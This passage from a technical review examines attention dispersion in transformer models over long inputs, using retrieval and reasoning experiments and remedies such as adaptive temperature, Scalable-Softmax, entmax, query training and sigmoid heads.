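Doubling the input from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens did not lower performance when the number of hard tokens stayed the same. Doubling it again lowered performance by about 7 points with filler and 9 with random passages. If 340 filler tokens add as much to the denominator as one hard token, the 102,000 filler tokens in the longest input add as much as 300 hard tokens, or about 1 percent of the competition. Extra competition from filler therefore can't explain the 7-point loss unless the score gaps changed. Half of the loss comes from HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts.

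### Retrieval from a million tokens

Long inputs can also contain thousands of separate documents. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to find one document among many in its input. Each document has a random four-digit code, and the model answers a query by generating the code of the right document. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens.

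BlockSearch encodes each document separately, with positions starting from zero, and the query always begins at position 300. Unfamiliar positions therefore can't explain why the model gets worse as the collection grows. BlockSearch was also trained with separate encoding, unlike the models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested without retraining.

Recall@1 is the percentage of queries for which the model's first choice is correct. The table shows it for BlockSearch and for a dense retriever trained from the same base model, both on MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. A dense retriever turns every document and query into a vector and picks the document whose vector is most similar to the query's. The attention columns are for layer 19 of BlockSearch, where it starts to commit to an answer. The attention mass is the median over the six heads that carry the retrieval signal.

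| Documents | BlockSearch | Dense retriever | Mass on correct document | Its share of the layer's attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The attention output shrank by only 36 percent as the collection grew, but the share of it that came from the text of wrong documents rose from 0.28 to 0.87. The model was retrieving wrong documents. It was not giving a default answer, since it still produced 78 different codes for 100 queries with 10,000 documents.

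The dense retriever's results show that the task itself gets harder as the collection grows. The retriever scores each document independently, so dispersion across documents can't affect it, yet it loses 75 points. The largest collection contains the correct documents for 400 queries and 24 similar but wrong ones for each query. The smaller collections keep all 400 correct documents and add a random sample of the wrong ones. From the smallest collection to the largest, the total number of documents grows by a factor of 20, while the average number of wrong documents similar to a given query grows by a factor of 96, from about 0.25 to 24.

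The HotpotQA results are better evidence of a problem specific to BlockSearch. As the number of documents grows from 500 to 10,000, the dense retriever's Recall@1 falls only from 99.0 to 79.5 percent, but BlockSearch's falls from 97.0 to 0.5 percent.

### How much of the loss comes from the number of documents

Gollapudi and colleagues also measured how much of the loss of attention comes from having more documents. When the collection grows from 500 to 10,000 documents, the odds of attention falling on the correct document rather than on the others drop by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents explains a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 comes from the correct document's scores falling relative to the others. In natural logarithms, the total drop is 7.94, with 3.00 from the number of documents and 4.94 from the fall in the average gap G, defined earlier. This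 is direct evidence that score contrast can weaken as an input grows.

The correct document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9. BlockSearch encodes each document separately, so new documents can't change the correct document's keys. The codes do vary between collections, but Gollapudi and colleagues found that this changed the highest score by at most 0.17. The query vector at layer 19 must therefore have changed. The query's tokens also attend to the whole collection in earlier layers, so dispersion or wrong retrievals there could have distorted that vector. This fits what Veličković and colleagues expected, that flattening in one layer reduces the spread in later ones, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more documents from that of closer competitors.

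Misranking also increases with the number of documents. For 98 percent of queries over 500 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranks the correct document first. This falls to 33 percent with 5,000 documents and 8 percent with 10,000. The paper's main results table instead gives values close to 100 percent at every size, but its text and a repeat of the experiment on another small model both support the decline. The 33 percent figure is higher than the model's Recall@1 of 18.8, which Gollapudi and colleagues take as a sign that attention finds documents the model then fails to name. However, the measure counts a success if any of 16 heads is right, and the model has no way to identify that head for a given query.

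Recall@1 also fell in other models, though dispersion has not been shown to be the cause in all of them. For a version of BlockSearch built on SmolLM2-360M, it fell from 85.3 percent to zero on MS MARCO, and the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.64 to almost zero. For Gemini-3-flash, with no special training, it fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent. Researchers can't inspect Gemini's attention, and its Recall@1 was within 4 points of the dense retriever's at every size, so harder competition among documents could explain most of its decline without any dispersion.

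### What a length-aware softmax and a shortlist recovered

Gollapudi and colleagues then tested two changes. They trained one version of BlockSearch with Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies scores by a learned factor times the logarithm of the number of documents. The other change uses the attention scores at layer 16 to shortlist 256 documents, and later layers attend only to those. The table gives Recall@1 for the largest collections, which have 10,000 documents (about 8,600 for Natural Questions).

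| Model | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| With Scalable-Softmax | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| With shortlist | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| With both | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Dense retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

The paper's text gives slightly different values for some of these cells, such as 17.8 instead of 16.5 for Scalable-Softmax on MS MARCO, but the pattern is the same.

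The large recovery on HotpotQA suggests that the correct document was still identifiable in the middle layers. On MS MARCO, the layer-16 scores put the correct document among the top 32 of 10,000 for 84 percent of queries, and among the top 256 for 96 percent. Even with this shortlist, the model named the correct document first for only 18.8 percent of queries.

The number of documents can't explain this remaining failure on MS MARCO, because BlockSearch trained with 256 documents and the shortlist also has 256. But the shortlist contains the documents that look most relevant, so the model now has to choose among close candidates. Its top five guesses included the correct document for 47.5 percent of queries. Misranking is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the remaining errors, especially since the dense retriever also reaches only 20.2 percent.

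With 10,000 documents, the Scalable-Softmax version of BlockSearch gave the correct document an attention mass of 0.019. This was about 11 times the original model's value but still under 2 percent, less than its Recall@1 of 16.5 percent might suggest. The original BlockSearch had similar results with 5,000 documents, where its attention mass was 0.018 and its Recall@1 was 18.8 percent. Attention mass and Recall@1 therefore move together across the two models, though both can sometimes find the correct document without giving it most of their attention.

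On LIMIT, a test in which queries ask for people who like a particular thing, the benefit shrinks as the collection grows. The Recall@1 of BlockSearch with both changes fell from 30.5 percent with 500 short biographies to 13.5 percent with 10,000, and was still falling. The dense retriever scored 2.9 percent with 10,000.

### Entropy and errors in long chains of reasoning

Context also grows when a model writes out its reasoning, because every step adds text the model may need later. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that required rearranging a list by swapping neighboring items and writing down the new order after each swap. One mistake could make all the later steps wrong. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34 percent of those that needed 30.

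In five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, higher attention entropy went with lower accuracy (correlations between −0.68 and −0.74). In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was stronger in the last quarter of the layers (−0.74) than in early layers (−0.42).

Guo and colleagues warn that entropy and errors both depend on the number of steps. Longer chains give a model more chances to make a mistake and more tokens to attend to, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. They add that entropy rises partly by definition, because its maximum grows with the number of tokens.

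The second problem may be large enough to account for the whole increase. If a head's scores keep the same distribution and each step adds the same number of tokens, its entropy rises by log₂((s + 1)/s) bits at step s, which is 0.07 at step 20 and 0.024 at step 60. A prompt as long as ten steps would reduce the increase at step 20 to 0.05. The measured increase was 0.023 to 0.031 bits per step. The tested models fall to 50 percent accuracy between 19 and 31 steps, and in that range attention may therefore have spread out less than it would have from the extra tokens alone.

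Even in Guo and colleagues' error model, entropy plays a small part. It starts at about 4.2 bits and grows by 0.023 per step, or 0.55 percent, while matching the observed errors requires growth of about 5 percent per step. Entropy supplies only about 11 percent of that. The rest would have to come from falling attention to the tokens that record the current state, but Guo and colleagues did not measure this attention. Measuring it would be informative, because in these puzzles a language model normally needs the order it wrote down in the previous step.

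Unfamiliar positions are an unlikely cause, because each answer had at most 8,192 visible tokens, and cutting Llama-3.3-70B's available context from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 left the point of 50 percent accuracy unchanged. Failure to use the retrieved information is more plausible. In 27 percent of the failed attempts Guo and colleagues analyzed, the main error was applying an operation wrongly, which can happen even if the model has read the current state correctly. Another 35 percent mixed up parts of the state, which could result from dispersion, misranking or a copying mistake. Errors also made further errors more likely, so a model can attend to the right tokens and still continue from a wrong state.

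### Unfamiliar positions and positional bias

Position is a more serious alternative explanation in ordinary language models than in BlockSearch. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a U-shaped bias, in which tokens near the beginning and end of the input get more attention whether or not they are relevant. An answer in the middle could then lose weight because of its position, even if the number of competitors stays the same. After standard fine-tuning, an attention sink dominated the weights, and only 13.5 percent of the attention went to the context's content.

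*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) tests the role of rotary position encoding, which most of these models use. Accuracy and the attention mass on the target fell sharply as the context grew, and fell faster when the researchers switched the encoding off. The researchers conclude that dispersion is the main cause of failure, partly because training the model briefly on each test input restored some of the mass and improved accuracy. But a model trained with position encoding may need it to recognize the target, so switching it off could weaken score contrast for reasons unrelated to length. The experiment also doesn't show how the encoding behaves at distances that were rare in training.

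Comparing inputs of the same length mostly separates the effect of competing text from the effect of distance. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Qwen2.5-7B read 128,000-token inputs and answered 81.0 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when filler surrounded the answer, but 42.5 percent when random Wikipedia passages did. Shuffling the passages in both cases made the answer equally likely to be near the beginning, middle or end. Long distances alone therefore can't explain the lower score, though they might make the model more vulnerable to competing text.

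A longer context can also cause errors after a model has found the right passage. *The First Drop of Ink* cites Du and colleagues (2025), *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, as evidence that length by itself can lower performance. Putting more attention weight on the right passage may not correct such errors.

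## What sharpening the attention reveals about cause

If flatter attention causes a model's errors, sharpening the attention should remove them. Researchers usually develop sharpening methods to improve models, but each method also tests whether flatter attention causes the errors. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the method changes.

### What each kind of remedy can test

The cleanest test is to rescale a trained model's attention scores, for example by lowering the temperature. This changes neither the parameters nor the ranking of the tokens in each row, so if accuracy rises, a lack of sharpness was part of the problem. Strictly, this holds only for a single attention layer, because rescaling every layer also changes the vectors that later layers receive, and their scores can then change for reasons other than their own temperature.

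Retraining a model with a different normalizer, the function that turns scores into weights, is a weaker test because the new model also learns different queries, keys and values, any of which could explain a better result. Changing the scores directly, such as by updating the query matrix for each input, has a similar problem because it can widen the score gaps and improve the ranking at the same time.

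If the wrong token has the highest attention score, rescaling the scores cannot fix the error. Replacing softmax with another normalizer in a trained model cannot fix it either, as long as higher scores still get more weight. Retraining the model or changing the queries could give the right token the highest score, but that improvement would not be evidence that dispersion caused the error.

When sharpening doesn't help, the cause is ambiguous too. The sharpening may have been too weak, it may have disturbed heads that need to average, or the values may already have lacked the information. There may also have been little to gain because the inputs were nearly identical. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such inputs produce nearly equal weights and proves that reweighting them can barely improve on a plain average, so a flat row over near-duplicates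 does little harm.

### Adaptive temperature

Veličković and colleagues lower the temperature only in rows that are already flat. Their method first computes the weights at a temperature of 1 and measures their entropy H. If H is at most 0.5, the row stays as it is. Otherwise a fitted polynomial predicts a new temperature,

$$\frac{1}{T} = -1.791 + 4.917H - 2.3H^2 + 0.481H^3 - 0.037H^4$$

and the method computes the weights again. It never raises the temperature above 1, because that would flatten the row further.

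In the earlier row of 20 tokens with a gap of 4, H is 1.33 and the formula gives a temperature of 0.59, which raises the important token's weight from 0.74 to 0.98. In the misranked row, the scores are 4, 3 and eighteen zeros, and the important token has the score of 3. H is 1.52 and the temperature is 0.54, which lowers the important token's weight from 0.22 to 0.13. The formula sharpens both rows because it depends only on entropy.

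Veličković and colleagues fitted the polynomial on the maximum-finding task. They discarded every list in which the top-priority item already had the highest score, because the best temperature for such a list is zero. For each remaining list, they tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the one that gave the top-priority item the most weight. The polynomial was therefore fitted only to misranked lists, where too low a temperature concentrates weight on the leading wrong item and too high a temperature spreads it across the many low-scoring ones.

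They then applied the method to the trained one-head network without changing any parameters. The network was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items, and the last column shows how much of the drop from that accuracy the method recovers.

| Items | Standard softmax | Adaptive temperature | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% | 5% |
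| 512 | 70.1% | 72.5% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% | 9% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% | 3% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% | 2% |

The gains are statistically significant at every size from 64 items up. Only the temperature changed, so some of the errors came from attention that was too flat. But even the largest gain, 3.9 points at 1,024 items, recovers less than 10 percent of the loss.

The rule sharpens attention too gently to test whether dispersion causes less than a tenth of the errors. The lowest temperature the polynomial can produce is about 0.41, which makes the score gaps 2.4 times as large. Suppose again that the scores are ten times the priorities and the priorities are evenly spaced. Among 1,024 items, a temperature of 0.41 would raise the top item's weight from 0.01 to only 0.02. Raising that weight to 0.5 would take a temperature of about 0.014.

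With the published coefficients, the formula also doesn't sharpen rows with entropy above about 5.9, equivalent to about 380 equally weighted items, because the predicted temperature has risen back to 1 by that point. This may be one reason the gains shrink beyond 1,024 items.

### Why zero temperature is not the answer

Attention cannot disperse at a temperature of zero, but Veličković and colleagues expect lower accuracy there, because the large scores that sharp attention requires make misranking more likely. If a wrong item scores highest, a temperature of zero removes all the weight that softmax would otherwise leave on the right one.

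They give no accuracy figures for zero temperature, though these would be more informative than the results for adaptive temperature. The task has ten random classes. If the head ranks the right item first on a fraction p of lists, and the rest of the network reads any single item correctly, accuracy at zero temperature is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{10}$$

At 1,024 items, this exceeds standard softmax's 53.8 percent if p is above 0.49. Measuring it would show directly how many errors remain without dispersion.

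### Adaptive temperature in a language model

Veličković and colleagues also tested adaptive temperature on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which a language model carries out thirty algorithms in text, including sorting and graph search. Adding the fitted rule to an already trained model did not work well. Their explanation is that a number often takes up several tokens, so a head has to attend to all of them, while the rule was fitted on a task with one right item.

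Veličković and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 2B on the benchmark, one with standard softmax and one with adaptive temperature in every head. The adaptive version did better on nearly all thirty algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm, whose texts fill a large part of the model's context. They suspect these texts are too long for a polynomial fitted on much shorter inputs.

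This is good evidence that the method is useful, but weaker evidence about cause. During fine-tuning, the model could learn queries and keys that suit the new rule, so the improvement might come partly from better ranking.

### Scaling the scores with length

Adaptive temperature depends on a row's entropy and ignores the number of tokens. Scalable-Softmax depends on the number of tokens and ignores the entropy. It multiplies every score by s log n, where s is a learned number and n is the number of tokens. Each exponential then becomes a power of n. For one important token with a gap of D over equal competitors, the weight is

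$$a = \frac{n^{sD}}{n^{sD} + n - 1}$$

The result depends on whether sD is above or below 1, the same kind of threshold as in the theory of critical scaling:

| Tokens | Weight if sD = 0.8 | Weight if sD = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1,024 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Scalable-Softmax can cancel the effect of extra competitors if the gap is wide enough and stays the same as the input grows. It can't compensate for a gap that shrinks below the threshold, and it can't correct the rank of a misranked token.

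The BlockSearch results fit this. Scalable-Softmax recovered much of the lost accuracy on HotpotQA but less on MS MARCO, where the correct document's scores had also fallen relative to those of other documents. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a new model with Scalable-Softmax, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharper attention.

Hayase and Karakida's test on Qwen-7B-Chat comes closer, because stronger sharpening improved an already trained model's predictions on long texts. But in *The First Drop of Ink*, sharpening attention with a temperature of 0.9 made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate. The results may differ because Hayase and Karakida sharpened attention only beyond the model's training length. They also measured prediction loss over whole texts, and that loss can fall even if the model gets no better at retrieving a single fact.

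### Normalizers that give some tokens zero weight

Entmax is a family of normalizers that, unlike softmax, can set weights to exactly zero. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, write it as

$$a_i = \left[(\alpha - 1)s_i - \tau\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here s_i is the score of token i, and the brackets with a plus sign replace negative numbers with zero. The threshold τ makes the weights add up to 1. The setting α controls how sparse the weights are. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax, and α = 2 gives sparsemax.

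Sparsemax gives each token a weight equal to its score minus τ, or zero if that is negative. If four tokens have scores of 2, 1.6, 0.5 and 0, and only the top two keep any weight, then (2 − τ) + (1.6 − τ) = 1, so τ = 1.3 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The other two scores are below 1.3, so those tokens do get zero weight.

| Normalizer | Score 2 | Score 1.6 | Score 0.5 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
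| Softmax | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Entmax, α = 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Sparsemax, α = 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

A token always gets zero weight if its score is at least 1/(α − 1) below the highest, which is 1 for sparsemax and 5 for α = 1.2. An important token with a large enough gap therefore keeps all the weight however long the input is, even though its scores stay bounded. With a smaller gap it loses some weight, but far less than under softmax. For one important token with a gap of 4 over equal competitors, the weights are:

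| Tokens | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.2 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.46 | 1 |

With α = 1.2, the weight in this example never falls below 0.33. Entmax still spreads attention out when many tokens tie for the highest score, because they share the weight equally.

### Entmax in a frozen image model

CLIP is a model trained to match whole images with captions. Zohra and colleagues used it to label parts of an image by comparing each patch's vector with the vectors of class names such as "horse". They replaced softmax with entmax (α = 1.2) in the image encoder's last attention layer, without retraining the model. Because no attention layer follows it, the swap can't change attention scores in any other layer.

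They also tried lowering the same layer's temperature to 0.5 and, separately, removing tokens at random, as many as entmax had set to zero. The table shows the results for two sizes of CLIP on Pascal VOC, a set of images with labeled regions. The measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes.

| Last attention layer | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
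|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Random removal | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| Entmax | 21.8 | 10.9 |

Lowering the temperature changes only the sharpness of the attention rows, and it produced 72 percent of entmax's gain in the smaller model and 59 percent in the larger one. Flat attention in this layer therefore caused part of the error. Zohra and colleagues conclude that entmax's threshold is better than sharpening alone, but they tested only one temperature, and a lower one might have closed the gap.

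The labeled regions also showed which tokens were important without using attention weights. For a horse patch, for example, the important tokens are the other horse patches. Entmax usually increased the mass on these patches, and it helped most where softmax had put much of its weight on other classes.

The exception was a version of the smaller model in which Zohra and colleagues compared value vectors with each other instead of queries with keys. Its attention was already concentrated on the right class, so entmax removed useful weight and lowered its score on Pascal VOC from 45.3 to 42.5.

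With softmax, the ordinary query-key scores gave an overlap of 13.4 on larger images, while these value-based scores gave 45.3. Sharpening the query-key attention with entmax raised the overlap only to 23.3, so which tokens scored highest mattered much more than how sharply the model favored them. Deleting the residual connection from the last block also raised the overlap to 30.4, so part of the error came from outside the attention weights.

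The benefit of entmax grew with image resolution. When the number of patches in the larger model rose from 256 to 1,024, entmax's gain on Pascal VOC rose from 4.8 to 6.2 points. More competing tokens could explain this, but the softmax version also improved slightly, from 6.1 to 6.5, so entmax wasn't reversing a drop in performance. The main mismatch here is between matching whole images and labeling their parts. The experiment shows that diffuse attention can cause errors, but not that unfamiliar images made it diffuse.

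### Training the queries on each input

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* tests a method that changes the scores themselves. A language model reads a long input once and stores its keys and values, then takes 32 training steps. Each step updates only the query matrices, based on how well the model predicts a random stretch of 128 tokens from the input. The stored keys and values stay valid, so the model doesn't have to read the whole input again.

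The motivation for sharpening is that the score gap needed to guarantee a target token a fixed weight grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does when all competing scores are equal. In an input of 100,000 tokens, a gap of 13.7 over every competing score is enough to give the target a weight of 0.9.

A common alternative is to let the model write intermediate reasoning, called thinking tokens, before it answers. The study argues that this can't help when the gap is too small. If a thinking token gives the needed fact a weight of 0.02, the fact contributes only 2 percent of the weighted average that the attention head computes for that token, and writing more tokens with the same parameters doesn't change that.

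The study acknowledges an exception to this argument. Each thinking token has its own query, and one of these queries might give the fact a large weight. If the model then writes the fact down, later tokens can attend to the copy. Thinking tokens did help on average in the study's benchmarks.

The theory also doesn't cover the training steps that the new method actually uses. The study proves that a small step widens the target's margin over the competing tokens if the step directly minimizes −ln a, where a is the target's attention weight. Such a step moves the query towards the target's key and away from the attention-weighted average of all keys. The actual steps instead minimize the error in predicting random stretches of text and use no information about which token is the target, so whether they widen the target's margin is an empirical question.

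The researchers planted one error in computer code or a log of bank transactions and measured how much attention Qwen3-4B gave to it. The table compares thinking tokens with query training.

| Task and length | Mass, thinking | Accuracy, thinking | Mass, query training | Accuracy, query training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 512 tokens | 0.64 | 50.0% | 0.58 | 45.7% |
| Code, 2,050 | 0.38 | 21.6% | 0.51 | 41.6% |
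| Code, 10,000 | 0.12 | 10.0% | 0.35 | 20.2% |
| Transactions, 512 | 0.46 | 36.0% | 0.42 | 28.0% |
| Transactions, 2,536 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 0.41 | 14.4% |
| Transactions, 9,560 | 0.04 | 1.0% | 0.25 | 8.4% |

At 512 tokens, thinking put more attention on the error and gave better answers than query training. On longer inputs, query training did better on both. Within each task, higher attention mass always went with higher accuracy, whichever method produced it. For example, query training on 10,000 tokens of code gave nearly the same mass and accuracy as thinking on 2,050 tokens. This is some of the most direct evidence that losing attention weight on the important tokens matters.

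The transaction task shows that attention mass doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. With query training, lengthening the log from 512 to 2,536 tokens halved accuracy but barely changed the mass, which went from 0.42 to 0.41. The model may find the suspicious transaction and still misjudge it, since it has to check the arithmetic and compare entries.

The masses are also surprisingly large for averages over every head and layer, because attention sinks usually take much of the weight. New queries can reorder the tokens, so a higher mass could come from better ranking as easily as from sharper attention.

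On two collections of long-document tasks, the average scores were:

| Model and benchmark | Plain prompting | Thinking | Query training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, LongBench-v2 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ZeroScrolls | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, LongBench-v2 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZeroScrolls | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

The study's headline gains for the 4-billion-parameter model, 12.6 and 14.1 points, compare query training with plain prompting. Compared with thinking, which uses a similar amount of computation, the gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points. In the larger model, thinking alone added 10 points on LongBench-v2, a larger gain than query training made over thinking.

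If query training works by restoring retrieval, it should help less with summaries, which draw on the whole text. As expected, it made little difference on most summarization tasks, but it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on government reports from 24.9 to 33.5. Query training may also help by adapting the model to the text's subject and style. Comparing it with equally long training on a similar but unrelated text would help separate this effect from that of restored retrieval.

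### Mixing softmax and sigmoid heads

Another way to reduce competition is to weight each token separately. Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026), in *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, trained small language models from scratch with 12 heads per layer, using softmax in some heads and a sigmoid function in the others. With t visible tokens, a sigmoid head gives token i the weight

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + t\,e^{-s_i}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + t}$$

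The other tokens' scores don't appear in this formula. In the earlier row of 20 tokens, raising one other token's score from 0 to 3 lowers the important token's softmax weight from 0.74 to 0.59 but leaves its sigmoid weight at 0.73.

A sigmoid head still loses sharpness with length, because its formula depends on the sequence length t. For an important token with score 4 among 1,000 tokens, the weight is 0.05, the same as under softmax with competitors at zero. With this kind of sigmoid attention, strong distractors don't reduce a token's weight, but a growing number of tokens does.

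Kang and colleagues trained all their models on general web text and then tested them on 15 other kinds of text without further training. These are some of the resulting perplexities, where lower is better:

| Text | 12 softmax heads | 6 of each | 12 sigmoid heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (as in training) | 21.3 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| arXiv papers | 105.0 | 99.5 | 76.9 |
| PubMed papers | 64.3 | 60.5 | 47.2 |
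| Math word problems | 28.2 | 27.6 | 23.4 |
| Reddit posts | 38.3 | 38.1 | 39.4 |
| Tweets | 133.7 | 140.1 | 152.9 |

The choice of normalizer mattered little on familiar text and much more on unfamiliar text. The all-sigmoid model had the lowest perplexity on eight kinds of text and the all-softmax model on three. Kang and colleagues write that each of the five mixtures they tested was best on at least one kind of text, but in their table the mixture with 3 softmax and 9 sigmoid heads never is.

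They suggest that short, informal texts depend on a few tokens, which suits the competition between tokens in softmax, while technical texts spread the relevant information over many positions. If so, softmax does badly on arXiv papers because it leaves out too much of that information, which is nearly the opposite of dispersion.

Their measurements don't settle the cause. The attention entropy figures are averages over the 15 unfamiliar kinds of text, with no comparison to familiar text and no identification of important tokens. The sigmoid heads became sharper as their number grew, but this difference between trained models doesn't show what went wrong in the softmax heads under shift. The results also come from a single model size, 124 million parameters.

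### Whether subtracting two softmax rows undoes dispersion

Differential attention, which improved the dynamic-graph models, subtracts a second softmax row from the first. Veličković and colleagues doubt that it avoids dispersion, because both rows may already have dispersed before the subtraction. Tran, Xue and colleagues (2026) prove in *SEMA* that differential attention does disperse.

They first extend the dispersion theorem to any attention that applies a positive, continuous function φ to each score and divides by the total. For bounded scores, φ has a smallest value m and a largest value M, so every weight lies between m/(nM) and M/(nm). The difference between two such weights is then at most

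$$\frac{M}{nm} - \frac{m}{nM} = \frac{M^2 - m^2}{nMm}$$

which also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For softmax with a spread of 5.69, the average in Gemma 2B, this limit is about 296/n, practically the same as without the subtraction. Entmax is outside the theorem because its threshold depends on the whole row. Tran and colleagues avoid the problem in their own image model by using attention only within small windows, where the number of tokens is fixed, and a plain average for the rest.

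The proof concerns the size of the weights and doesn't show that the important token's information is lost. Tran and colleagues acknowledge one advantage of subtraction. It allows negative weights, so competitors no longer have to keep a minimum positive share. Suppose the important token has a gap of 4 over 999 equal competitors. The first row gives it 0.052 and each competitor 0.00095. If the second row gives every token 0.001 and λ is 0.95, the competitors' weights almost completely cancel and the important token keeps 0.051. Its weight is still small, but nearly all of the output now comes from it, and a later layer could scale that output up.

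The cancellation works this well only because the competitors all have the same score. A close distractor would not be cancelled unless the second row also gave that distractor extra weight. On a long enough input, the remaining signal would also become too small for the computer's number format to represent. So differential attention disperses in the limit, but it can make the signal cleaner at lengths that occur in practice.

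### What sharpening costs

Sharper attention is more sensitive to small errors in the scores. With two tokens, a small change in their score gap changes each weight by a(1 − a)/T times that amount, where a is one token's weight and T is the temperature. This factor peaks at 1/(4T) when the tokens are tied, so dividing the temperature by ten makes the weights ten times as sensitive near a tie.

Suppose two tokens are equally useful, but a random error gives one a score 0.5 above the other. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. At 0.1, they are 0.993 and 0.007. If the two values contain independent errors of the same size, the first mixture reduces the error variance by 47 percent compared with using one token alone. Sharpening removes most of that benefit, because the second mixture reduces the variance by only about 1 percent.

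If only one token is useful and the random error puts the other one ahead, sharpening does more harm. The useful token has a weight of 0.38 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.007 at 0.1. Later layers then receive almost no information from the useful token with which to correct the mistake.

Exact zeros carry the same risk. In CLIP, Zohra and colleagues got the best results with mild sparsity in only the last layer or two, and stronger sparsity began to remove relevant patches. Zeros can also hinder learning. If the important token's score is below the entmax threshold, raising it slightly leaves its weight at zero, so training gets no signal from that row to raise the score.
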